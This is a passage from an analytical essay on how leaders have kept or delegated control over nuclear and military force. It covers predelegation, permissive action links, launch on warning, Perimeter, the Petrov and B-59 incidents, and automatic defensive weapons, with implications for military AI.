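President John F. Kennedy left the instructions in force, and Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Later that year Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, said publicly that commanders had such authority. Johnson denied it. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

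By 1968 the instructions had the codename Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental.

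It is unclear how the orders came to be so broad. Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command had allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". But the first US nuclear war plan, in 1960, provided for a massive attack on the whole communist bloc, including China. The commandant of the Marine Corps said it would be unfair to attack China if it had done nothing. Perhaps the instructions became looser, or perhaps they required commanders to carry out a war plan that made no such distinction.

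On 14 October 1968, during a series of meetings mostly about Vietnam, Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders. Commanders would retaliate only against the country that had attacked, could give a limited response to a small or accidental strike, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, told Johnson that the existing arrangement "was dangerous". Johnson approved the changes the next day.

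Much less is public about the years after Johnson, and Burr found nothing to show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the authority. In 1998 *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported from unnamed sources that some elements still existed. The White House declined to comment. At least three presidents chose to keep predelegation, but nobody outside the government can say whether their successors abandoned it.

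### Locks that only a code can open

While Eisenhower was loosening control over the top commanders, the United States was placing nuclear weapons at NATO bases across Europe, many of them for use by allied forces. Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he stopped sending more until there were plans to put locks on them. His advisers worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had come to similar concerns after touring the bases. Its members wanted Americans to hold a master control in case of seizure or a "Colonel's Revolt", according to a hearing transcript from the National Security Archive.

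The locks became known as permissive action links. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explained the design in an attached memo. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until someone entered a preset number. On bombs that were hard to modify, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to go off. Crews of short-range missiles would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

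Wiesner thought the locks would give "probably decisive" protection against a lone disturbed individual and would deter troops from using weapons without permission, even in combat. He was less confident that the locks would stop an organised group or a foreign power that had captured a weapon and had time to work on it. That would require a weapon that disabled itself when someone tampered with it, and engineers had not yet developed one.

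Officers objected mainly that a lock could stop them from firing when they were supposed to, which is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier. They thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough, given how quickly crews might need them. Some civilians shared the concern. According to another extract from the National Security Archive, Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, told General Lyman Lemnitzer at the hearing that the committee supported locks but feared a decision to fit them to every weapon before anyone had experience using them. The committee saw no need for locks on weapons that Americans kept on their own ships, where the locks might cause delay.

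Wiesner answered that the code could be kept at any level of command. In an emergency, leaders could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a lock alone did not determine who controlled the weapon. A president who holds the only code can veto the use of every weapon, but if the guard also has the code, the lock protects mainly against thieves.

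Predelegation makes this problem worse. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who has to act after losing contact with the president must already have everything needed to issue a valid order, including any codes. The same commander could therefore issue an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below. Locks on weapons also restrain an organisation only as far as it allows them to. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was eight zeros for years because the Air Force did not want a code to slow it down. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses permissive action links with other launch controls.

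The locks were also no help during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Kennedy had ordered them only that June, and the full programme was due to take until 1964. He feared that an attack on Cuba might lead the Soviets to strike American missiles in Europe, and that the missile crews might then fire. As the History News Network recounts, he asked for a new order forbidding them to fire without his approval. The Joint Chiefs replied that such instructions already existed and objected to sending new ones, but Kennedy insisted. He evidently did not trust crews under attack to follow a standing order, although he had left Eisenhower's predelegation in place.

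### Launch on warning

A leader who fears a surprise attack can also keep the decision to launch and make it sooner. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. A human still gives the order, but has only minutes to find out whether the attack is real.

Bombers had offered a way around this. In 1958 Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control, which let the government send nuclear-armed bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning and have them circle until they received an order to attack or return. Missiles can't wait or turn back once launched, and a group of government planners concluded in 1960 that it was "questionable" whether the United States should ever fire them based only on a warning system. They preferred to wait for sensors on the ground to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded.

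*Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes the technology that made a faster nuclear response possible. New radars promised about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and early warning satellites followed around 1970. Crews could launch Minuteman missiles, which entered service in 1962, within about 30 seconds. In 1971 a naval officer told a government advisory committee that the president would have "about 20 minutes" to decide whether to launch on warning.

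Many officials disliked launch on warning. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to arms control talks in 1970, told his Soviet counterparts that relying on possibly fallible signals would be "very dangerous". Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, considered launch on warning inexcusably dangerous in a crisis, but thought the United States might have to adopt it if its silos became vulnerable.

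Other officials wanted the Soviets to think that the United States might launch on warning. Frank Perez, a State Department analyst, argued in 1971 that a Soviet leader who expected the American missiles to be gone before his own arrived would see little point in striking first. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep the Soviets uncertain about American policy. Unlike with predelegation, leaders saw some value in an enemy believing that they might respond too quickly to be talked out of it. But they wanted this benefit without committing themselves, which is what Reiter would expect.

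The option to launch on warning formally entered the US war plan on 1 October 1979. Harold Brown, who was secretary of defense by then, had suggested in 1971 that the United States should be able to launch on unambiguous warning, though he admitted this was not a "sure tactic". Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recalled that the whole force had been geared to launch on warning well before the option became official.

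The danger of this depended on how often false alarms occurred. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of long-range radar were false, while the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Even one a year is too many for a system that fires automatically. If people checked each alarm and caught 99 out of 100 false ones, one would still get through every century on average, and the chance of at least one during a 40-year Cold War would be about a third. A president who received it might still decide not to launch, but would have very little time to work out that it was false.

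Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, came close to passing on such an alarm. An aide woke him in the night to say that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. He was about to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. He didn't wake the president because there had been time to check a second set of sensors. Someone had put a training tape into a warning computer. Burr dates this to 1980, though most accounts place the training-tape error in November 1979.

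### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was the Soviet answer to the fear of decapitation. In the usual account it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff, the Soviet high command, switched the system on. It was not meant to be able to start a launch in peacetime.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
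3. If they found them, the system tried to contact the General Staff. If the General Staff answered, the decision remained there.
4. If nobody answered, authority to launch passed to a few officers on duty in a protected bunker.
5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

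Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact makes a mistake less likely. If each had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely indicated during a crisis, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But they might not be independent. If conventional bombing had already cut the General Staff's communications, a false sensor reading would be enough to meet both conditions. The chance would return to 1 in 1,000, and the officers in the bunker would be the only safeguard left.

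Accounts disagree about how much those officers had to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a lower-level official deciding whether to launch, and Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, describes a system that would inform launch officers, who could then retaliate without further instruction. According to Horowitz's own summary in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the system would transfer authority to local commanders and also fire the communication rockets, with an order to strike the United States. If the system fired the rockets by itself, the bunker officers might have had nothing to decide, and the crews who received the order would have had no reason to doubt that it came from Moscow.

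The sources also differ on whether the system was ever fully deployed. Schwartz and Horowitz state flatly that Moscow deployed it, but Horowitz's article acknowledges disagreement on this point. Klare cites Russian media reports that the system still exists and now uses some form of AI. These reports are weak evidence because Russia benefits if its enemies believe them.

Reiter interprets Perimeter as always having required a human decision. This fits most descriptions of the system, and Soviet leaders who controlled their military so tightly probably wanted it that way. But the public evidence does not rule out a more automatic version.

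Some features of Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, had American counterparts. The United States also had command rockets, six unarmed Minuteman missiles that could broadcast orders to bombers and missile crews. American launch messages were largely automatic once a person had triggered them. In Perimeter, however, a machine determined when the leaders were out of reach, and therefore who was in charge. That was a serious decision to delegate, even if people decided what to do next.

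Perimeter may also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait. A leader who is sure someone will retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If it worked as most accounts describe, Perimeter delegated the decision about who was in charge after an attack, and reduced the time pressure on the more dangerous decision of whether to launch on a warning.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

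In September 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on watch. Klare describes him waiting, unsure whether to believe the warning, before telling his superiors that he thought, correctly, it was a computer error.

Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, while he expected a real American attack to involve many more. He also knew that the system was new and that the operators of other sensors had not seen any missiles.

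*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats the Petrov incident as the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly causing a nuclear war. But Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the political leadership would still have had to believe him and decide to respond. They might well have done so, though nobody can know.

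The case shows that a human can catch an error that a machine has missed, but not how often people do. Even if watch officers caught only half of such errors, a single success would be unsurprising. The record is also biased, because an officer's failure to catch a false alarm could have led to a war with few survivors to record it. The other known false alarms add some evidence, but in Brzezinski's case other sensors exposed the error before human judgment played much of a role.

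A modern warning algorithm can report how confident it is, and a programmer could easily add a rule to flag an attack by five missiles as suspicious. Klare therefore overstates the case when he writes that machines are not capable of Petrov's doubts. Petrov's advantage was that he could notice something odd that nobody had told him to look for.

### Poseidon, a nuclear weapon without a crew

Horowitz concedes that Russia's Poseidon torpedo is a large exception to the restraint he sees elsewhere. The torpedo, which President Vladimir Putin revealed in 2018, runs on nuclear power and is meant to cross an ocean. Schwartz and Horowitz include underwater drones of this kind among the unusual weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defences.

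A human would presumably still decide to launch the torpedo, and a ballistic missile also has no crew and cannot be recalled. But a ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, while a torpedo moving at 100 kilometres an hour would need 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres. In that time the war might end or the leaders might change their minds, and they might struggle to stop the torpedo because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. It would also have to navigate, and perhaps avoid enemy ships, by itself. Little is public about how much of this Russia intends to leave to software.

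Few weapons are slower than Poseidon, so time pressure is a poor explanation for its automation. It makes more sense as a way to guarantee retaliation against a country with missile defences, which would make its purpose similar to Perimeter's. With both systems, Soviet or Russian leaders accepted less control later in exchange for more confidence that their forces could strike back.

### Delegating to people instead of machines

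When American and Soviet leaders feared decapitation, they mostly delegated to people. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson relied on their generals, and by most accounts the Soviet leadership relied on officers in a bunker. Machines gave warnings, checked whether leaders were still in contact and transmitted orders. No machine is confirmed to have had the authority to start a nuclear war, which supports Reiter's view.

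In 1959, leaders had little temptation to delegate nuclear decisions to machines, because no computer could distinguish a border clash from an invasion, while a general could at least try. Leaders who chose people may have deeply preferred human judgment, or they may just have thought people were more competent. If competence was the reason, a government would be more likely to rely on software that seems to assess attacks better than its officers do.

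The people they chose were also less of a safeguard than they might seem. Under the Furtherance orders, a general who had lost contact with the president was supposed to attack both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had struck first. This was close to a fixed rule that a human carried out. The general could have refused to attack a country that had done nothing, but militaries select and train officers to carry out such orders. Johnson's advisers did not remove the danger until 1968, at least four years after he approved the instructions.

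People can also exceed their orders, as LeMay apparently intended to do. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* argues that subordinates are generally less sensitive than a president to the full range of foreign policy concerns, and that delegating below the secretary of defense moves control of war from civilians to soldiers. The article also predicts that presidents will face pressure to delegate to AI as warfare speeds up.

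Using people had advantages. Eisenhower could meet his commanders, explain what he wanted and choose the ones he trusted, and they could hand the decision back as soon as they reached him. People could also doubt what they were told, but they needed time and information to act on that doubt. All these arrangements reduced one or the other, as when launch on warning left a president only minutes to decide.

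The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have been in an even worse position than Petrov, who could compare the satellite warning with other sensors and had superiors to make the final decision. They would have received their authority only because the system had detected signs of a nuclear attack and could not reach anyone in command. If the system was wrong, the people best placed to tell the officers would have been the commanders it had failed to reach.

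## Leaders' control of forces in crises and conventional wars

Nobody ever had to carry out Eisenhower's instructions or act on an order from Perimeter. Crises and conventional wars are a harder test of leaders' control, because armies moved in them and officers sometimes did things no leader had ordered. If wars often start through such unordered actions, a leader's wish to stay in charge does little to prevent them.

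### July 1914 and the railway timetables

The First World War is the usual example of a war that leaders failed to control. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and less than six weeks later most of Europe's great powers were fighting. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, Gavin describes an explanation based on railways, though he notes that historians have since challenged it. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, so it planned to send most of its army west by train, defeat France, and then move the troops east before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not respond therefore weakened the German plan. Every government had a reason to call up its army first, and once hundreds of thousands of men were moving on a fixed schedule, leaders would struggle to stop or redirect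 them.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called this "war by timetable". In Austria-Hungary, for example, the army's chief of staff had to know by the fifth day of mobilisation whether he would be fighting Russia as well as Serbia, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's part in the war. Until then he could reroute the trains without losing much time. Beliefs about war added to the hurry. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win quickly, although machine guns and barbed wire were making defence stronger. Such a mobilisation plan resembles a fixed rule, because generals write it years ahead and it leaves leaders few choices on the day.

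The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks that leaders kept more control than this account suggests, a case that Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debated in *New Light on 1914?*. He argues that when Russian ministers decided on early military preparations on 24 and 25 July, they evidently understood that Germany might respond, because they tried to hide the preparations. In his view, the German generals who pressed for mobilisation were reacting to intelligence about those preparations, not just following a schedule. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could also still change course. He had assumed that Russia was bluffing, but after learning on 29 July that it had ordered a partial mobilisation, he told Austria-Hungary at three the next morning to accept a negotiated settlement.

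Bethmann then gave up. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, quote Trachtenberg's earlier verdict that there had been "only an abdication of control". Yet Trachtenberg largely accepts the opposing argument that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. He adds, however, that governments had begun to take a settlement seriously only because the military preparations had frightened them.

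Two critics in the same debate, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argues that it preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia, since it might not get a better chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. This does not support the timetable theory, because a government that gets a war it wanted has not lost control of events. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, takes a position in between, arguing that Bethmann chose to take a "calculated risk" by backing a local war, though he could not control whether it became a continental one.

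On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wrongly believed that Britain had offered to keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that he could not improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, until he learned of the misunderstanding. He had no plan ready for sending the army east instead, because the general staff had dropped its plan for a mainly eastern campaign the year before, in peacetime and under no time pressure.

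### Inadvertent escalation since 1945

Reiter (2025) leaves 1914 out of his evidence because, as he explains in the *Introduction* to his book, aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications made inadvertent escalation much less likely after 1945, so earlier cases are not a close comparison. This is reasonable, but it limits what can be predicted from his findings. If leaders stayed in control because they could see more and reach their forces faster, weapons that fight too quickly for leaders to follow might take that advantage away.

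In *Brinkmanship* (2025), Reiter finds that crises have almost never turned into wars by accident since 1945, and that in the few exceptions no state was creating the danger on purpose. Frightened governments might have given way before an accident could happen, which would leave no wars to count. So Reiter also searches two data sets of all attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states for any that succeeded because the other side feared an accidental war. He finds only the Cuban missile crisis, which he calls a partial exception.

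Reiter then uses government archives to reinterpret the famous crises. He argues that when Soviet planes flew dangerously close to Western ones during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the Soviet Union was not trying to create a risk of war. He also denies that American brinkmanship prevented a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during the Taiwan Straits crises of 1954 and 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan's government held. He considers all the major Cold War crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, much less dangerous than most people believe.

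Any count of inadvertent wars depends heavily on what qualifies as inadvertent. Scheideler, in *Inadvertent War*, cites the political scientist Janice Stein's account of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, made a series of moves to deter Israel from attacking Syria, and Israel responded with a pre-emptive attack. Nasser may not have intended to start a war, but Israel's cabinet voted for it. The war therefore counts as inadvertent if one side's mistake is enough, but not if the definition requires that neither side chose it. Very few wars could meet that stricter definition, because somebody normally orders the first large attack.

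Reiter's finding is also compatible with many disastrous mistakes. *Why Nations Still Fight*, which covers significant uses of force between states since 1945, reports that miscalculations are often responsible for war. A leader who attacks because he wrongly expects a quick victory is still in control in Reiter's sense, as would be a leader who attacked on bad advice from a computer.

More recent crises mostly fit Reiter's view. In 2025 Reiter pointed to border clashes between India and Pakistan that stopped well short of a major war, and to that year's fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States. Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences and did not attack American warships in the Persian Gulf. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) cites an Iranian-backed drone strike that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between Iran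 and the United States. The war with Iran in 2026 shows that such restraint can be temporary, but it would count against Reiter's view only if it had begun without a decision to go to war.

Leaders may be careful partly because they think crises are dangerous. In *Just Like Yesterday?*, Avey (2023) reviews four books by scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons have made states compete less, and finds that even these books support the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation discourages war. If so, the reassuring record that Reiter describes depends on leaders continuing to see crises as dangerous.

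### What Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control over Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The day before, forces on both sides did several dangerous things that neither leader had ordered.

Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without asking Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but he decided to wait. CNAS cites this as an example of leaders stepping back from war. The same day, another U-2, on a flight to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air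 missiles took off from Alaska to protect it.

American destroyers had also found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and were dropping small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. The Americans didn't know that B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were running down, the heat on board was extreme, and it had lost contact with Moscow.

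According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior staff officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him down. Other submariners dispute this and doubt that Savitsky came close to firing. Arkhipov's account emphasised a later moment, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky took this for an attack. Accounts differ on what Savitsky's orders allowed, but the crew did not need a code from Moscow to fire the torpedo.

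Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, whose work Hymans and colleagues discuss, argue that incidents like these do not remove human choice. Somebody still has to decide how to respond to an accident, and when a leader loses control of a subordinate, the choice passes to the subordinate. On B-59, the people aboard controlled the torpedo even though Khrushchev did not. Pauly and McDermott add that people differ greatly in how well they control their emotions under stress, so the outcome may depend on who is in the submarine.

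Reiter could answer that even a nuclear torpedo would not have automatically led to a wider war, since Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. But Kennedy's restraint after losing one pilot is weak evidence of what he would have done after losing a destroyer and its crew to a nuclear weapon.

The incident also isn't a simple argument for keeping humans in charge. A computer programmed to fire back when it detected explosions close to the hull might have mistaken the practice charges for an attack, as Savitsky reportedly did, but one that required a signal from Moscow would not have fired.

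### Whether the record reflects luck

No crisis has yet led to nuclear war, but that would not be surprising even if crises were quite dangerous. Suppose that there have been 20 serious nuclear crises, and that each had the same independent chance, p, of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − p)²⁰

If each crisis had carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the world would still have had a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one in all 20. That chance would fall below 1 in 20 only if the risk per crisis were above about 14 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but it can't distinguish well between a risk of 5 per cent per crisis and one of 0.1 per cent. The difference matters because, at 5 per cent, another 20 crises would have a 64 per cent chance of producing a nuclear war, compared with about 2 per cent if the risk were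 0.1 per cent.

The objection is much weaker against Reiter's claims about conventional war. There have been hundreds of international crises since 1945, and an accidental conventional war would have left plenty of survivors and documents, so the rarity of such wars is a real finding.

Counting crises may also miss some of the danger of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) describes 14 interrelated ways such a war could begin, some of which involve false alarms. A warning system can fail outside a crisis, and a leader who is good at managing crises may be no better than anyone else at recognising a faulty satellite reading.

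Archives show why a crisis ended peacefully. Kennedy decided not to bomb the missile site, and he might well have done the same again. Nobody put Arkhipov on B-59 to restrain its captain, so that part of the outcome looks more like luck. Pauly and McDermott suggested that perhaps "luck has played a bigger role than anyone is comfortable acknowledging" in keeping the war in Ukraine from spreading. Reiter shows that leaders usually try to keep crises under control, but he has not shown that they succeed as consistently.

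### Mission command and the pull of the centre

Leaders can watch a few dangerous units closely in a crisis, but a war involves far too many, so commanders have to leave most decisions to subordinates. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who led the Prussian general staff and was the uncle of the Moltke of 1914, saw this delegation as a strength. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) explain in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that he encouraged his subordinates to think for themselves and that his approach became what armies now call mission command.

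According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed mission command mainly because technology had let armies move so fast and over such distances that nobody could direct a battle from the centre. The article quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate promises to serve the superior's purpose in return for the freedom to decide how.

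Delegation saves the time subordinates would spend waiting for orders, but they may act in ways their superior would not have chosen. In August 1870 a Prussian divisional commander attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren, starting a battle that Moltke had not planned. Other commanders heard the guns and marched to help. The Prussians won, but with heavy casualties. Moltke could tolerate such surprises because the two countries were already at war, but a government trying to avoid war can't tolerate them as easily.

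Better communications might make mission command unnecessary if distance was what made it necessary. The telegraph reached the Crimean War in 1855, and Napoleon III was soon sending instructions from Paris to his generals outside Sevastopol. Radio also let distant superiors interfere, but Simonetti and Tripodi describe how the German army between the world wars used it to share information and coordinate units whose officers kept a lot of freedom.

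Digital maps and live video let generals watch their forces as well as talk to them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command could follow the advance of the US 1st Marine Division from afar. Its commander still had considerable freedom because, as Simonetti and Tripodi point out, his superiors chose not to interfere. In Afghanistan, superiors often did interfere, and in many cases the commander of the entire theatre had to approve a target even when a squad or platoon was carrying out the operation.

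### Lyndon Johnson and the bombing of North Vietnam

President Lyndon Johnson kept unusually tight control over Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. He approved many of the targets himself, often at Tuesday lunches with his secretaries of state and defense, and reportedly boasted that the Air Force couldn't bomb an outhouse without his permission. He also kept the bombers away from most of Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border. He feared that a badly chosen target would bring China into the war, as China had entered the Korean War in 1950.

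Control on this scale was slow. In April 1965 American reconnaissance found North Vietnam's first site for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles under construction. Commanders wanted to destroy it before it was ready, but Washington refused, partly because the attack might kill Soviet technicians. Johnson approved strikes on missile sites only after a missile shot down an American fighter on 24 July.

In South Vietnam, however, where most of the bombs fell, Johnson gave General William Westmoreland wide freedom in how to fight. Johnson kept control of the decisions most likely to widen the war and delegated much of the rest, even though the fighting in the South killed far more people. Reiter's theory would predict this pattern, which also means that a leader's desire for control may do little to protect civilians whose deaths do not threaten to start a bigger war.

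Johnson's method of choosing targets over lunch would be impossible in a campaign as fast as the one against Iran in 2026. A president who insisted on it would have to approve a list that other people or software had already drawn up.

### Whether automation will centralise command further

Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to pull decisions further towards the top. They use Boyd's model of combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, interprets what it sees, decides and acts. They think machines will do more of the observing, interpreting and acting, while senior leaders take over more of the deciding. A leader who has the same picture of the battlefield as a squad leader, and very little time, may see no reason to consult anyone in between. Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that political leaders will treat AI as an "all-seeing oracle" and bypass experienced staff, and that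 they will be more tempted to start wars that seem to put few of their own soldiers at risk.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is more hopeful. It argues that commanders should adjust the degree of centralisation to the mission, and suggests that Western armies are well placed to use AI to help junior officers rather than to supervise them. Its evidence for decentralisation comes from the early months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many observers credited Ukrainian successes to mission command and contrasted it with Russia's more rigid style. But Ukraine's soldiers were also defending their own country against a badly planned attack, so it is hard to say how much the command style contributed.

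The examples from Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that technology alone does not determine how much superiors interfere, since they interfered more in one war than in the other with similar equipment. Central control also needs working communications, which an enemy will try to jam. When communications fail, a person or machine at the front has to decide. Simonetti and Tripodi expect autonomous systems to control tactical actions in those conditions, although they also predict more centralised command.

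These predictions are more compatible than they seem. A general who takes decisions away from 200 captains will not have time to make them all, and may rely on software to make or recommend most of them. Command would look more centralised on an organisation chart, but many of the captains' decisions would have moved to software.

### Rulers who fear their own officers

Some rulers also keep decisions away from officers because they fear a coup. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined the military consequences in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Such rulers tend to promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training, discourage units from communicating with each other and make commanders refer decisions upwards. These measures make it harder to organise a coup, but also harder to fight a capable enemy.

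One of Talmadge's cases is Iraq under Saddam Hussein, whose army performed poorly for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam allowed better training and gave his generals more freedom, and in 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days. North Vietnam, another of her cases, was also a dictatorship, but its leaders had little fear of a coup and let their officers use initiative. In Talmadge's account, how threatened the ruler feels by the army therefore matters more than whether the country is a democracy.

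Machines might seem to solve this problem, given Horowitz's argument about autocrats. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, adds in a Modern War Institute article that automation could let such a ruler limit involvement in nuclear forces to a few trusted officials, and he names China, North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples. He also stresses the quality of the information autocrats receive. The Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. Its input data were often biased, and the results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

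VRYAN can also support the opposite conclusion. A ruler whose officials tell him what he wants to hear has good reason to distrust a machine that depends on their reports. He would also have to trust the engineers who wrote and maintained the software, and plotters or foreign hackers who broke into it might gain control of far more than a single disloyal colonel could. If the machine could launch weapons after losing contact with him, a plotter might set it off by cutting the line. A ruler this suspicious might prefer weapons that are slow to use, with several rival groups watching each other.

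China's long-standing practice fits that preference. James Johnson notes that China has kept its warheads separate from its missiles and that there is no evidence it has given officers advance authority to launch. Its army also has political commissars who share authority with commanders, which puts loyalty ahead of speed. Johnson thinks the wish to keep control central could make automation more attractive to China's leaders, and he points to the government's use of AI to monitor its own citizens. But this surveillance is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because a facial recognition error rarely endangers the government.

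Chinese military writing offers some support for both views. For years official newspapers have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which is a reason to want help from machines. Chinese defence researchers have also published doubts about whether military AI is reliable enough to trust.

Short warning times may force leaders to choose between launching quickly and keeping physical control of warheads. The Pentagon has reported since the early 2020s that China is moving part of its nuclear force towards launch on warning. Missiles that have to launch within minutes need their warheads already attached, so China's leaders would lose a physical barrier against unauthorised use. They would then have to rely more on codes, software or the loyalty of the crews.

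## What commanders have let deployed weapons and targeting systems do

Governments that protect their nuclear weapons with codes and rival officers have placed much looser controls on guns that shoot at missiles. In 1980 the US Navy put its first automatic Phalanx gun on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. Commanders have since had more than 40 years to decide how much such weapons should do on their own, and whether to give weapons that attack the same freedom.

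### Guns and missiles that can fire by themselves

According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that can do everything from searching for a target to checking whether the target was destroyed. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, so it can fire for about 20 seconds before the crew must reload. Crews can run it in automatic or manual mode, according to a naval training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*.

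Larger American warships also carry Aegis, which connects radar, computers and long-range missiles, and can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its operators control it partly through if-then rules called "doctrine statements". A rule might cover any object that approaches the ship below a certain height and above a certain speed without answering a friend-or-foe signal. The crew can set the computer to alert an operator when an object meets those conditions, or to respond automatically. A captain can therefore automate the response to sea-skimming missiles while requiring a person's approval for everything else.

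The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, gives its crews a cruder choice between two modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks its main flaw is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement.

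Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No airliners fly that high, and nobody would have worried much about a wasted shot during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

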